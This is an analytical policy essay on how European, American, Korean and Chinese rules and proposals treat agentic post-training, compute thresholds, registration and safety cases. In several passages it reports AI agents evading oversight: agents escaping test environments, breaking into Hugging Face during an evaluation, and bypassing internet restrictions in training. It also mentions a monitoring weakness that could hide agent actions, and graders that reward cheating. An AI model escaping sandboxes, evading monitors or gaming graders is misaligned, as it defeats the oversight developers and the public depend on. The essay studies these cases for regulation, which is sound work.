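The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulation on how it runs evaluations and fine proceedings took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces that regulation.

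The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, so it is not public whether Cursor was one of them. Mätzler adds that providers with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties.

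On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some from the press. Punto Informatico calls the earlier requests an investigation, but Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and said that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). None of these reports mentions a fine.

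None of them mentions a dispute over the one-third test either. The Commission has begun with large companies that train their own models, whose duties are clear and whose incidents made headlines. Even with these companies, it depends heavily on what they disclose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would be harder for modified models, because a company that estimates its own training compute to be below the one-third threshold has no duty to declare anything, so the AI Office would have to find the company before it could check the figure.

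## Reporting and registration laws in the United States and Asia

American state law is clearer about reinforcement learning than the European guidelines are. California's law explicitly counts compute used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold and way of counting, and the main federal bill would do the same. But these laws generally place their duties on a person who has used that much compute, and someone who downloads a finished model and trains it further has usually used very little.

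### California's two definitions

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The total includes the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

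These definitions work well for a laboratory that trains its own model further. Suppose it pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The laboratory has used a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier developer, though pretraining alone would not have made it one. If it planned both stages from the start, it arguably became a frontier developer as soon as pretraining began, because the definition includes the words "intends to use".

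Rollouts probably count too, because the law includes the computing "for" reinforcement learning, and generating attempts is a large part of that computing. The European test for modifiers, by contrast, may cover only the compute that updates the weights. Counting rollouts could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If the laboratory used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP to update the weights but generated four tokens for each one it trained on, the rollouts would add about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, raising the total from 8 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26.

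The rules apply differently to an outsider who trains someone else's model. Suppose a company has published the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a small team adds 10^22, the upper estimate for DeepSWE. The resulting agent is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the team itself has used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer and does not have to report. The original developer has duties for the model it released, but the definitions do not make it responsible for the team's agent.

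A regulator could argue the opposite, because the threshold applies to a total that includes the original run, and a "preceding foundation model" may well be another company's. On that reading, the original developer's compute would count toward the team's total. But every hobbyist who fine-tuned the model would then become a frontier developer, and the words about what the person "has used" would add very little. No court seems to have decided the point.

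If only a person's own compute matters, California's law has a wider gap than the European one. One company could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another could add 9 × 10^25 more. The finished agent would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and neither company would count as a frontier developer. In Europe, the second company would have used three times the compute that the one-third test allows. But few companies could use California's gap, because 9 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $63 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

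Composer falls outside the law on either reading. Even Composer 2.5 took about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP by the estimate used for the European rules, or 40% of the 10^26 threshold. It would reach the threshold only if Kimi K2.5 had been trained on about 78 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek or Alibaba report for their recent models. Composer 2.5 may therefore subject its developer to the heaviest European duties, but it creates no duties in California. Cursor's next model, at perhaps 4 × 10^26 FLOP, would be well over the threshold.

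Small teams are even further away. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest base model in the earlier table, would need about 9,000 training runs of DeepSWE's size to become a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models are above 10^26 in 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

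The training that enables a model to act hardly changes the compute total that decides whether SB 53 applies, which is odd because the harms the law covers are largely things that agents do. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law lists three routes to such an incident. A chat model could provide the first, which is expert help with a weapon. In the other two, the model itself acts, either by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

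### The $500 million test

SB 53 also defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, so a parent company with revenue above the threshold cannot avoid the test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

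Only large developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Other frontier developers must still publish a shorter report on each new or substantially modified model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

The revenue test applies only to developers that meet the compute test. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties as a frontier developer. A start-up with no revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has the lighter set of duties. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a start-up that grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

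The test matters less for agentic post-training than it might seem to. It exempts small companies that train very large models from scratch, and there are few of these. On the natural reading, the law already does not cover a small company that adds a little training to a downloaded model.

### New York's register of companies

New York comes closest to registration in the ordinary sense. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) are nearly identical to California's, including the reference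 to reinforcement learning, the test of what a person has used, and the $500 million threshold. The results for a laboratory, an outsider and Composer are therefore the same as in California.

New York adds a definition of "person" that includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies planned an agent together, and one did the pretraining and the other the reinforcement learning, the state might count their combined compute, which would close part of the gap in California's law. The definition would not cover a team that downloaded the weights without the developer's involvement. This is an interpretation, and the state's Department of Financial Services could settle the question through its broad power to make rules under the act.

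Only large frontier developers have to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains:

- the company's name and any other names it does business under
- its main address and its offices in New York
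- its major owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a private company (including former owners from the past five years) or at least 50% of a public one
- three people whom officials can contact.

The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. It also pays a share of the office's running costs. The office publishes a list of companies that have filed.

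The statutory list does not require a company to report anything about its models, including how many it has, how much compute they took or whether it has trained any of them to act as agents. Further training therefore doesn't change the reported information or require a new filing. The office can ask for more in its own form, so the register could become more informative without a new law. For now, the register is mainly useful for showing which companies accept that the act covers them.

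New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies have until then to register. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that developers would have to register "come November", but that was only when the state opened its registration portal, on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company required to register.

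Other parts of the act are more likely to reveal later training. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must give notice of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary, currently every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A large developer that trained an agent only to work on its own software would not have to publish a report on it, but would have to consider the agent in its summary.

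The definitions do not explain when a modification is substantial. Turning a chat model into an agent should qualify under any ordinary meaning of the word. One of Cursor's five-hour updates probably would not, although a few hundred of them together might. A company that releases every small change separately could argue that it never made a substantial one.

### The distillation clause New York dropped

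The original RAISE Act also covered some distilled models, which is important because many agents learn much of their skill from a teacher model. According to FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a frontier model was either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one that a developer made by distilling such a model. Counsel Stack's copy of the superseded text also requires that the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

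At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the act could have covered a student model trained with 7% of the usual 10^26 FLOP. The amended text drops the $5 million clause and covers a student model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The change most benefited large developers that sell smaller copies of their best models.

The old clause would have covered few small teams. SWE-Master's imitation stage took at most 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost a few thousand dollars at the same prices. The clause would also have applied only if SWE-Master's teacher models were frontier models.

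### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law uses the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours.

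The main new requirement in the Illinois act is a yearly audit. Developers must hire an independent third party to check whether they are complying with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the framework and audit requirements take effect later.

A compliance audit could be useful for agentic post-training, even though it doesn't test what a model can do. An auditor with access to a company's records might notice that the company had trained a released model into an agent without reassessing the risks, which a regulator who saw only the published reports could easily miss. But the audits are annual, and a company that releases several versions a day can change its model many times between them. A company that believes it is below 10^26 operations also doesn't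 hire an auditor, so the audits won't catch a developer that has left its rollouts out of the count.

### Federal orders and a pending bill

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The order did not set an amount of compute and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. Because developers can decline a review, the order creates no duty to report agentic post-training.

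The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It uses the 10^26 threshold and again counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it differs from the state laws in several ways that affect agents.

Its shorter definition of a frontier developer covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and omits the separate phrase about the computing power that person has used. This gives a regulator slightly more room to include an outsider who trains a model already above 10^26, but the natural reading is still that the entity's own training used the compute.

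Under the bill, a company is a large developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Spending is a better guide than revenue to who is training very large models, and the bill expressly includes spending on fine-tuning and modification. But $1 billion would pay for more than 40,000 runs like DeepSWE, at an estimated $23,000 each.

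The bill also defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the weights and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model. The original developer would therefore have to reassess the risk when it lets others train the model, a requirement that none of the state definitions makes explicit. A developer's own reinforcement learning is less clearly covered, unless it leads to a new feature or another change in deployment.

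The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California and New York count one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The bill would therefore cover many agent incidents that the states' definitions leave out. However, the official in charge could only raise the compute threshold, not lower it, even as more efficient training brings more capable models below it.

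### Whether Washington can override the states

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order did not itself cancel any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the other main attempts to curb state AI laws in 2026, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, and points out that none is a statute.

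The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have gone further by stopping states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not public at the end of the month.

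The choice between these versions could matter more for agentic post-training than anything in the bill's definitions. The November version would probably allow a state to lower its threshold or add a rule for people who modify open-weight models, but under the July version either change would risk imposing the kind of new obligation that the bill forbids.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the new Congress starts in January, and any bill the old one has not passed must be reintroduced. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law at the beginning of December.

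### South Korea's broader test for modifiers

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The act's safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the draft definition as a system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute that also meets criteria set by the science minister. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists those criteria as state-of-the-art technology and the potential for a wide and significant effect on life, safety or basic rights. A system must meet all three conditions for the safety duties to apply.

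"Cumulative" compute should include reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, but it is less clear whether rollouts count. According to the law firm Baker Botts, official guidelines offer several ways to measure compute, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs. These methods can produce very different figures for reinforcement learning, as they did for DeepSWE.

The duties normally fall on the developer who trained the system. ZwillGen adds that others may become responsible if they substantially modify it, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that changes its scope or risk profile. That example fairly describes turning a chat model into an agent, and it includes no minimum amount of compute.

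Another example is "retaining" at least a third of the parameters. This may be a misprint for "retraining", because a developer who retains parameters leaves them unchanged. If so, South Korea's one-third test is very different from the European Union's. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts all of a model's weights, so even a run as small as DeepSWE's would meet the South Korean test. A team could stay below one third by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

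Of these laws, South Korea's therefore seems to best cover an outsider who modifies a base model already above the threshold. It doesn't cover an outsider who starts from Qwen3-32B, because the finished agent's training compute would still be far below 10^26. This reading relies on a law firm's summary of the modification rules, and no enforcement has tested it. According to Shin & Kim, another law firm, the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or fines companies.

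According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a company with a high-performance system has to plan for risks, protect users and report the results to the ministry. This report covers measures already taken, so it also does not give the government advance notice of a training run, as a registration duty would.

### China's filing system

China regulates the service rather than the training run. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, regardless of how much compute it used. A company that used 10^22 FLOP to train Qwen3-32B into a general-purpose agent and opened it to the Chinese public could well have to file, even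 though the agent would fall below every American threshold.

The duty falls on whoever provides the service, including through an API, whether or not they trained the model. This avoids the question of whose compute counts, which arises in the United States.

The measures have no explicit rule for fine-tuned versions of a model that another company has already filed. In practice, the authorities allow a lighter local registration for applications that directly call a filed model. A company that has changed the weights would probably need its own filing, because it is no longer simply calling that model. This is an inference from the terms of the lighter procedure, which local offices may apply differently.

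The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company need not file an agent it uses only internally, however capable it is. The filing assessment also concentrates on prohibited content and training data, so a model can pass without anyone finding out what it could do when given a terminal and a long task.

### The laws compared

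In the table, "probably" marks an interpretation of the legal text. The American entries for who is responsible are based on the interpretation that only a person's own compute counts.

| Law | Trigger | Does later training count? | Who is responsible? | When does the duty begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, including reinforcement learning | A developer that has used, or intends to use, that much compute; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | By release of a new or substantially modified model; within 15 days of an incident |
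| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Yes; no separate rule for distilled models | As in California; only large developers register | From 1 January 2027: registration before developing, deploying or operating a model; a report by release; 72 hours for an incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Probably as in California; yearly audits for large developers | Mostly from 1 January 2027: a report before release; 72 hours for an incident; audits in a second wave |
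| Federal FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill, not in force) | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | Probably the developer whose own training used that much compute; fuller duties depend on revenue and spending | Safety framework one year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if later |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially wide impact | Probably | The developer that trained the system; sometimes a company that substantially modifies it | Once a system meets all the criteria; no fines for at least the first year |
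| China, generative AI measures | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Compute is irrelevant; a retrained model probably needs its own filing | The company that provides the service | Before public launch |

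## Rules that would cover agentic post-training

The DeepSWE team trained a downloaded model into a software agent for about $23,000, and no compute threshold in Europe or the United States would have required it to report the run. A rule covering such training would need a different trigger, such as a separate threshold for post-training, a test of the finished agent, the size of the company, the agent's release, the sale of hosted training, or the start of the training run.

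### Separate limits for later training

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill with a separate limit for fine-tuning, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. A new state office could have changed both compute figures from 2027.

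Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned with that much compute would have become a developer, and would have had to write a safety protocol and assess the model before using it. A model fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable precautions against the harm it might cause. The bill would therefore have made someone responsible for small modifications, which California's present law does not seem to do.

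Developers of open-weight models could fairly object that they can't control what others do with a model after downloading it. According to the committee's analysis, the duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, which answers part of this objection. A developer can also try to find the worst that others could do with a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

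*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes much lower limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. For any run above 10^22, the developer would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance. US and Chinese inspectors on site would then have to approve the run in writing.

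Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a separate limit for post-training because of open-weight models. They accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but think governments can stop people from modifying those weights extensively. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, even if the training resembles further pretraining.

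The table applies both sets of limits to the estimates for runs described earlier.

| Run | Added compute (FLOP) | SB 1047's fine-tuning clause | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One web agent | About 10^19 | Not covered | No approval needed |
| SWE-Master's imitation stage | Up to 4.6 × 10^21 | Not covered | No approval needed |
| Nebius agent | 6.9 × 10^21 | Not covered | No approval needed |
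| DeepSWE | 1.7 × 10^21 to 10^22 | Not covered | Probably no approval needed |
| R1-Zero | 1.2 × 10^23 to 6.6 × 10^23 | Not covered | Probably banned |
| Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Banned |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Banned |

Composer 2.5 used more than the 3 × 10^25 operations specified in SB 1047, but the clause would not cover it because its base model, Kimi K2.5, took far less than 10^26 operations and so was not a covered model. MIRI's limits would stop the companies' runs but allow the small runs that doubled or tripled a model's score. A limit would have to be about 10^21 FLOP to cover every software agent in the table.

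Low limits are also hard to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the limit falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, whereas DeepSWE used 64. Owners are easier to trace than buildings, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which Epoch AI linked only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company.

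Scher and colleagues would deal with this by moving every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, so that training anywhere else would be slow. At 30% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is too short a delay to deter people, and about eight months to reach 10^23, which might well deter them. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips from the factory, because few companies can make them.

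Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would instead add the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing its data to the base model's total. A distilled model's total would also include the compute used to train its teacher. US companies would register runs above 10^25 FLOP. A team that added 10^22 FLOP to a base model of 5 × 10^25 would have a model well over that threshold, but DeepSWE, like its base model, would stay below it. Small teams would also struggle to calculate their totals, since the companies that train the best teacher models rarely publish their compute figures.

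### Duties that depend on test results

A capability trigger applies to any agent that can do certain things, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training this way, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Several AI companies already use capability triggers voluntarily. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment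 for two weeks because of this evidence and the Hugging Face incident. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The following month, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) set out OpenAI's support for making capability-based rules mandatory nationwide.

Someone has to test an agent to find out whether the duty applies, which is a problem for small teams. A team with no duty to test may never learn that its agent is over the threshold, and full tests for dangerous abilities take experts and time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, addresses this by starting with inexpensive preliminary tests and adding more demanding measures only if a model does well enough on them.

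The preliminary tests could be very cheap indeed. Running an agent the size of DeepSWE once on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 64,000 tokens for each, takes at most

500 × 64,000 × 2 × (32.8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP,

leaving aside attention. At 5% of an H100's rated speed, that is about 12 chip-hours, or $30. Even if attention doubled the figure and the sandboxes added to it, the test would cost very little compared with the training. It would not show whether the agent was dangerous, only whether it was capable enough to need a closer look.

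A regulator would also have to specify the harness. GLM-4.7's scores in two harnesses fall on either side of 70%, so a trigger at that level would cover the model in one harness but not the other. A company could avoid the duty by testing its agent in a poor harness.

The choice of measure matters even more. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They propose to define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

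$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token $t_i$ of an $n$-token text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is a poor trigger for rules on agentic post-training. Pretraining lowers it directly, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, and a model can get much better at those without predicting ordinary text any better. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. It may still help to identify promising base models, since Cursor found that a lower loss on its own code correlated with higher rewards in later training. OpenAI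 would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and the choice of those would determine whether the limits covered agents.

### Duties on companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating their models individually. A company above some size would have to show that it manages its risks responsibly across all its work, including reinforcement learning, training teacher models for distillation, and agents that only its own staff use. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organizations, partly because this avoids disputes about which kinds of compute to count.

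Such a rule suits continuous training particularly well. Cursor retrains Composer several times a day, which makes it hard to decide which version is new enough to need a report, but the company doing the training is always clear.

The rule's obvious weakness is that it doesn't cover small teams. It might not cover a medium-sized company either, if the threshold were as high as the $1 billion of spending in the federal FRONTIER bill. The compute Cursor is estimated to have added for Composer 2.5 would cost about $24 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

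Supporters of a rule for large companies can reply that new abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. Small teams have then caught up on software tasks within a year or two, so a large company's own test results are a warning of what others will soon be able to build. This is a good reason to start with large companies. But the warning is useful only if someone can act on it, and the rule would create no duties for a small team that later builds the same thing.

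### Registering agents at release

A government could instead require anyone who offers an agent to others to register it. The entry might name the base model and whoever trained it further, list the agent's tools and permissions, and include its test results. Among the laws in force, China's filing system comes closest to this, although officials there concentrate on content. The requirement would apply regardless of compute, so a company selling a service based on DeepSWE would have to register, as would the largest developers.

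Registration at release, however, would come too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before the company had released them. Legislators could partly fix this by requiring registration when a company first puts an agent to work, including internally. SB 1047 had a similar provision, which required developers to assess a covered model before using it, not only before selling it. But companies would still train and test agents before registering them.

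The number of filings could also become unmanageable. If Cursor released a new version every five hours and had to register each one, it would file about 1,750 times a year. Because any chat model becomes an agent once someone puts it in a suitable harness, a broad definition could also cover every office worker who connects a model to a calendar. A workable register would probably list products, as a medical device register does, rather than training runs. It would require a new filing only when the provider adds important permissions or the agent's test results change substantially.

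### Checks by companies that host the training

Banks have to check who their customers are, and similar rules could apply to companies that sell computing. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such checks. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, ask about the customer's purpose, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the training down. This would have applied only to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s, whereas DeepSWE used 64 chips.

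Hosted reinforcement learning would be a better place for the checks. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang describe the OpenAI service they work on, which calls the customer's own tools and grader (a program that scores each attempt) over the internet during training. Everything a tool returns goes into the model's context, so OpenAI can see what the agent is learning to do.

A company that only rents out chips sees how many the customer uses and for how long. A company that hosts the training also knows which base model the customer is training, which actions the model can take and what earns a reward. If a grader rewards breaking into computers, the host can ask why, however little compute the customer buys. The host could also run a standard test before and after training, with the same harness both times.

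Customers can avoid the checks by downloading an open-weight model and renting ordinary chips, as the DeepSWE team's work shows. Rules on hosting would still cover anyone who wants to train a closed model, since only its owner or an authorized host has the weights. They would also cover teams that lack the engineering skill to run reinforcement learning themselves, though published recipes are making that group smaller. The remaining difficulty is that a grader can contain a company's trade secrets, so customers may not want the host to inspect it or pass details to a government.

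Hosted training carries its own risk, because a model may call live systems while it is being trained. Hang says that the service was the first to let OpenAI's models interact with the outside world during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face incident, the company decided that the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access. A host that lets a very capable model call customers' live systems during training would have to reconcile doing so with that decision.

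### Approving each training run

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past the company's internet restrictions while working on a search task and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

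OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

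*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI would apply it to training, before there is anything to deploy. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings surprises.

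The proposed guidelines address several problems described earlier. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should clean up their training tasks, correct graders that reward cheating, and have their own models attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically, which would address one of the failures on 20 September.

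A rule that applies before each run, or before a run continues, has the best timing of all the triggers because it would apply wherever the training takes place. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers.

The most serious objection is that the company writes, reviews and approves its own safety case. The September run already had one, and it rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. In a pilot review, two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

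The written assumption was still useful, because it showed exactly which part of the argument had failed. An outside inspector with access to the document could have tested that assumption before the run began. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the guidelines might not be enough but would be a great improvement if companies fully implemented them. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could turn the guidelines into standards that outsiders can check companies against.

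None of this yet applies to a team with a downloaded model. OpenAI's proposal is for frontier runs, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, counts fine-tuning as part of development but excludes downstream developers who build products on frontier systems. Extending the rule to everyone would be burdensome, though the extra compute may be modest. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, which would add 5–11% to the total compute of a run that generates between one and four tokens for each one it trains on. But the document must be signed by a head of safety, a chief scientist and a vice-president of research, and a five-person team doesn't have those roles.

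### Agents and bounded services

All these rules treat agentic post-training as one activity, although people use it to build very different things. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler distinguishes services from agents. A service performs a defined task with limited time and resources and delivers a result, while an agent pursues open-ended goals in the world over a long period. He argues that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, including ones that help to develop others, without anyone building a single general agent.

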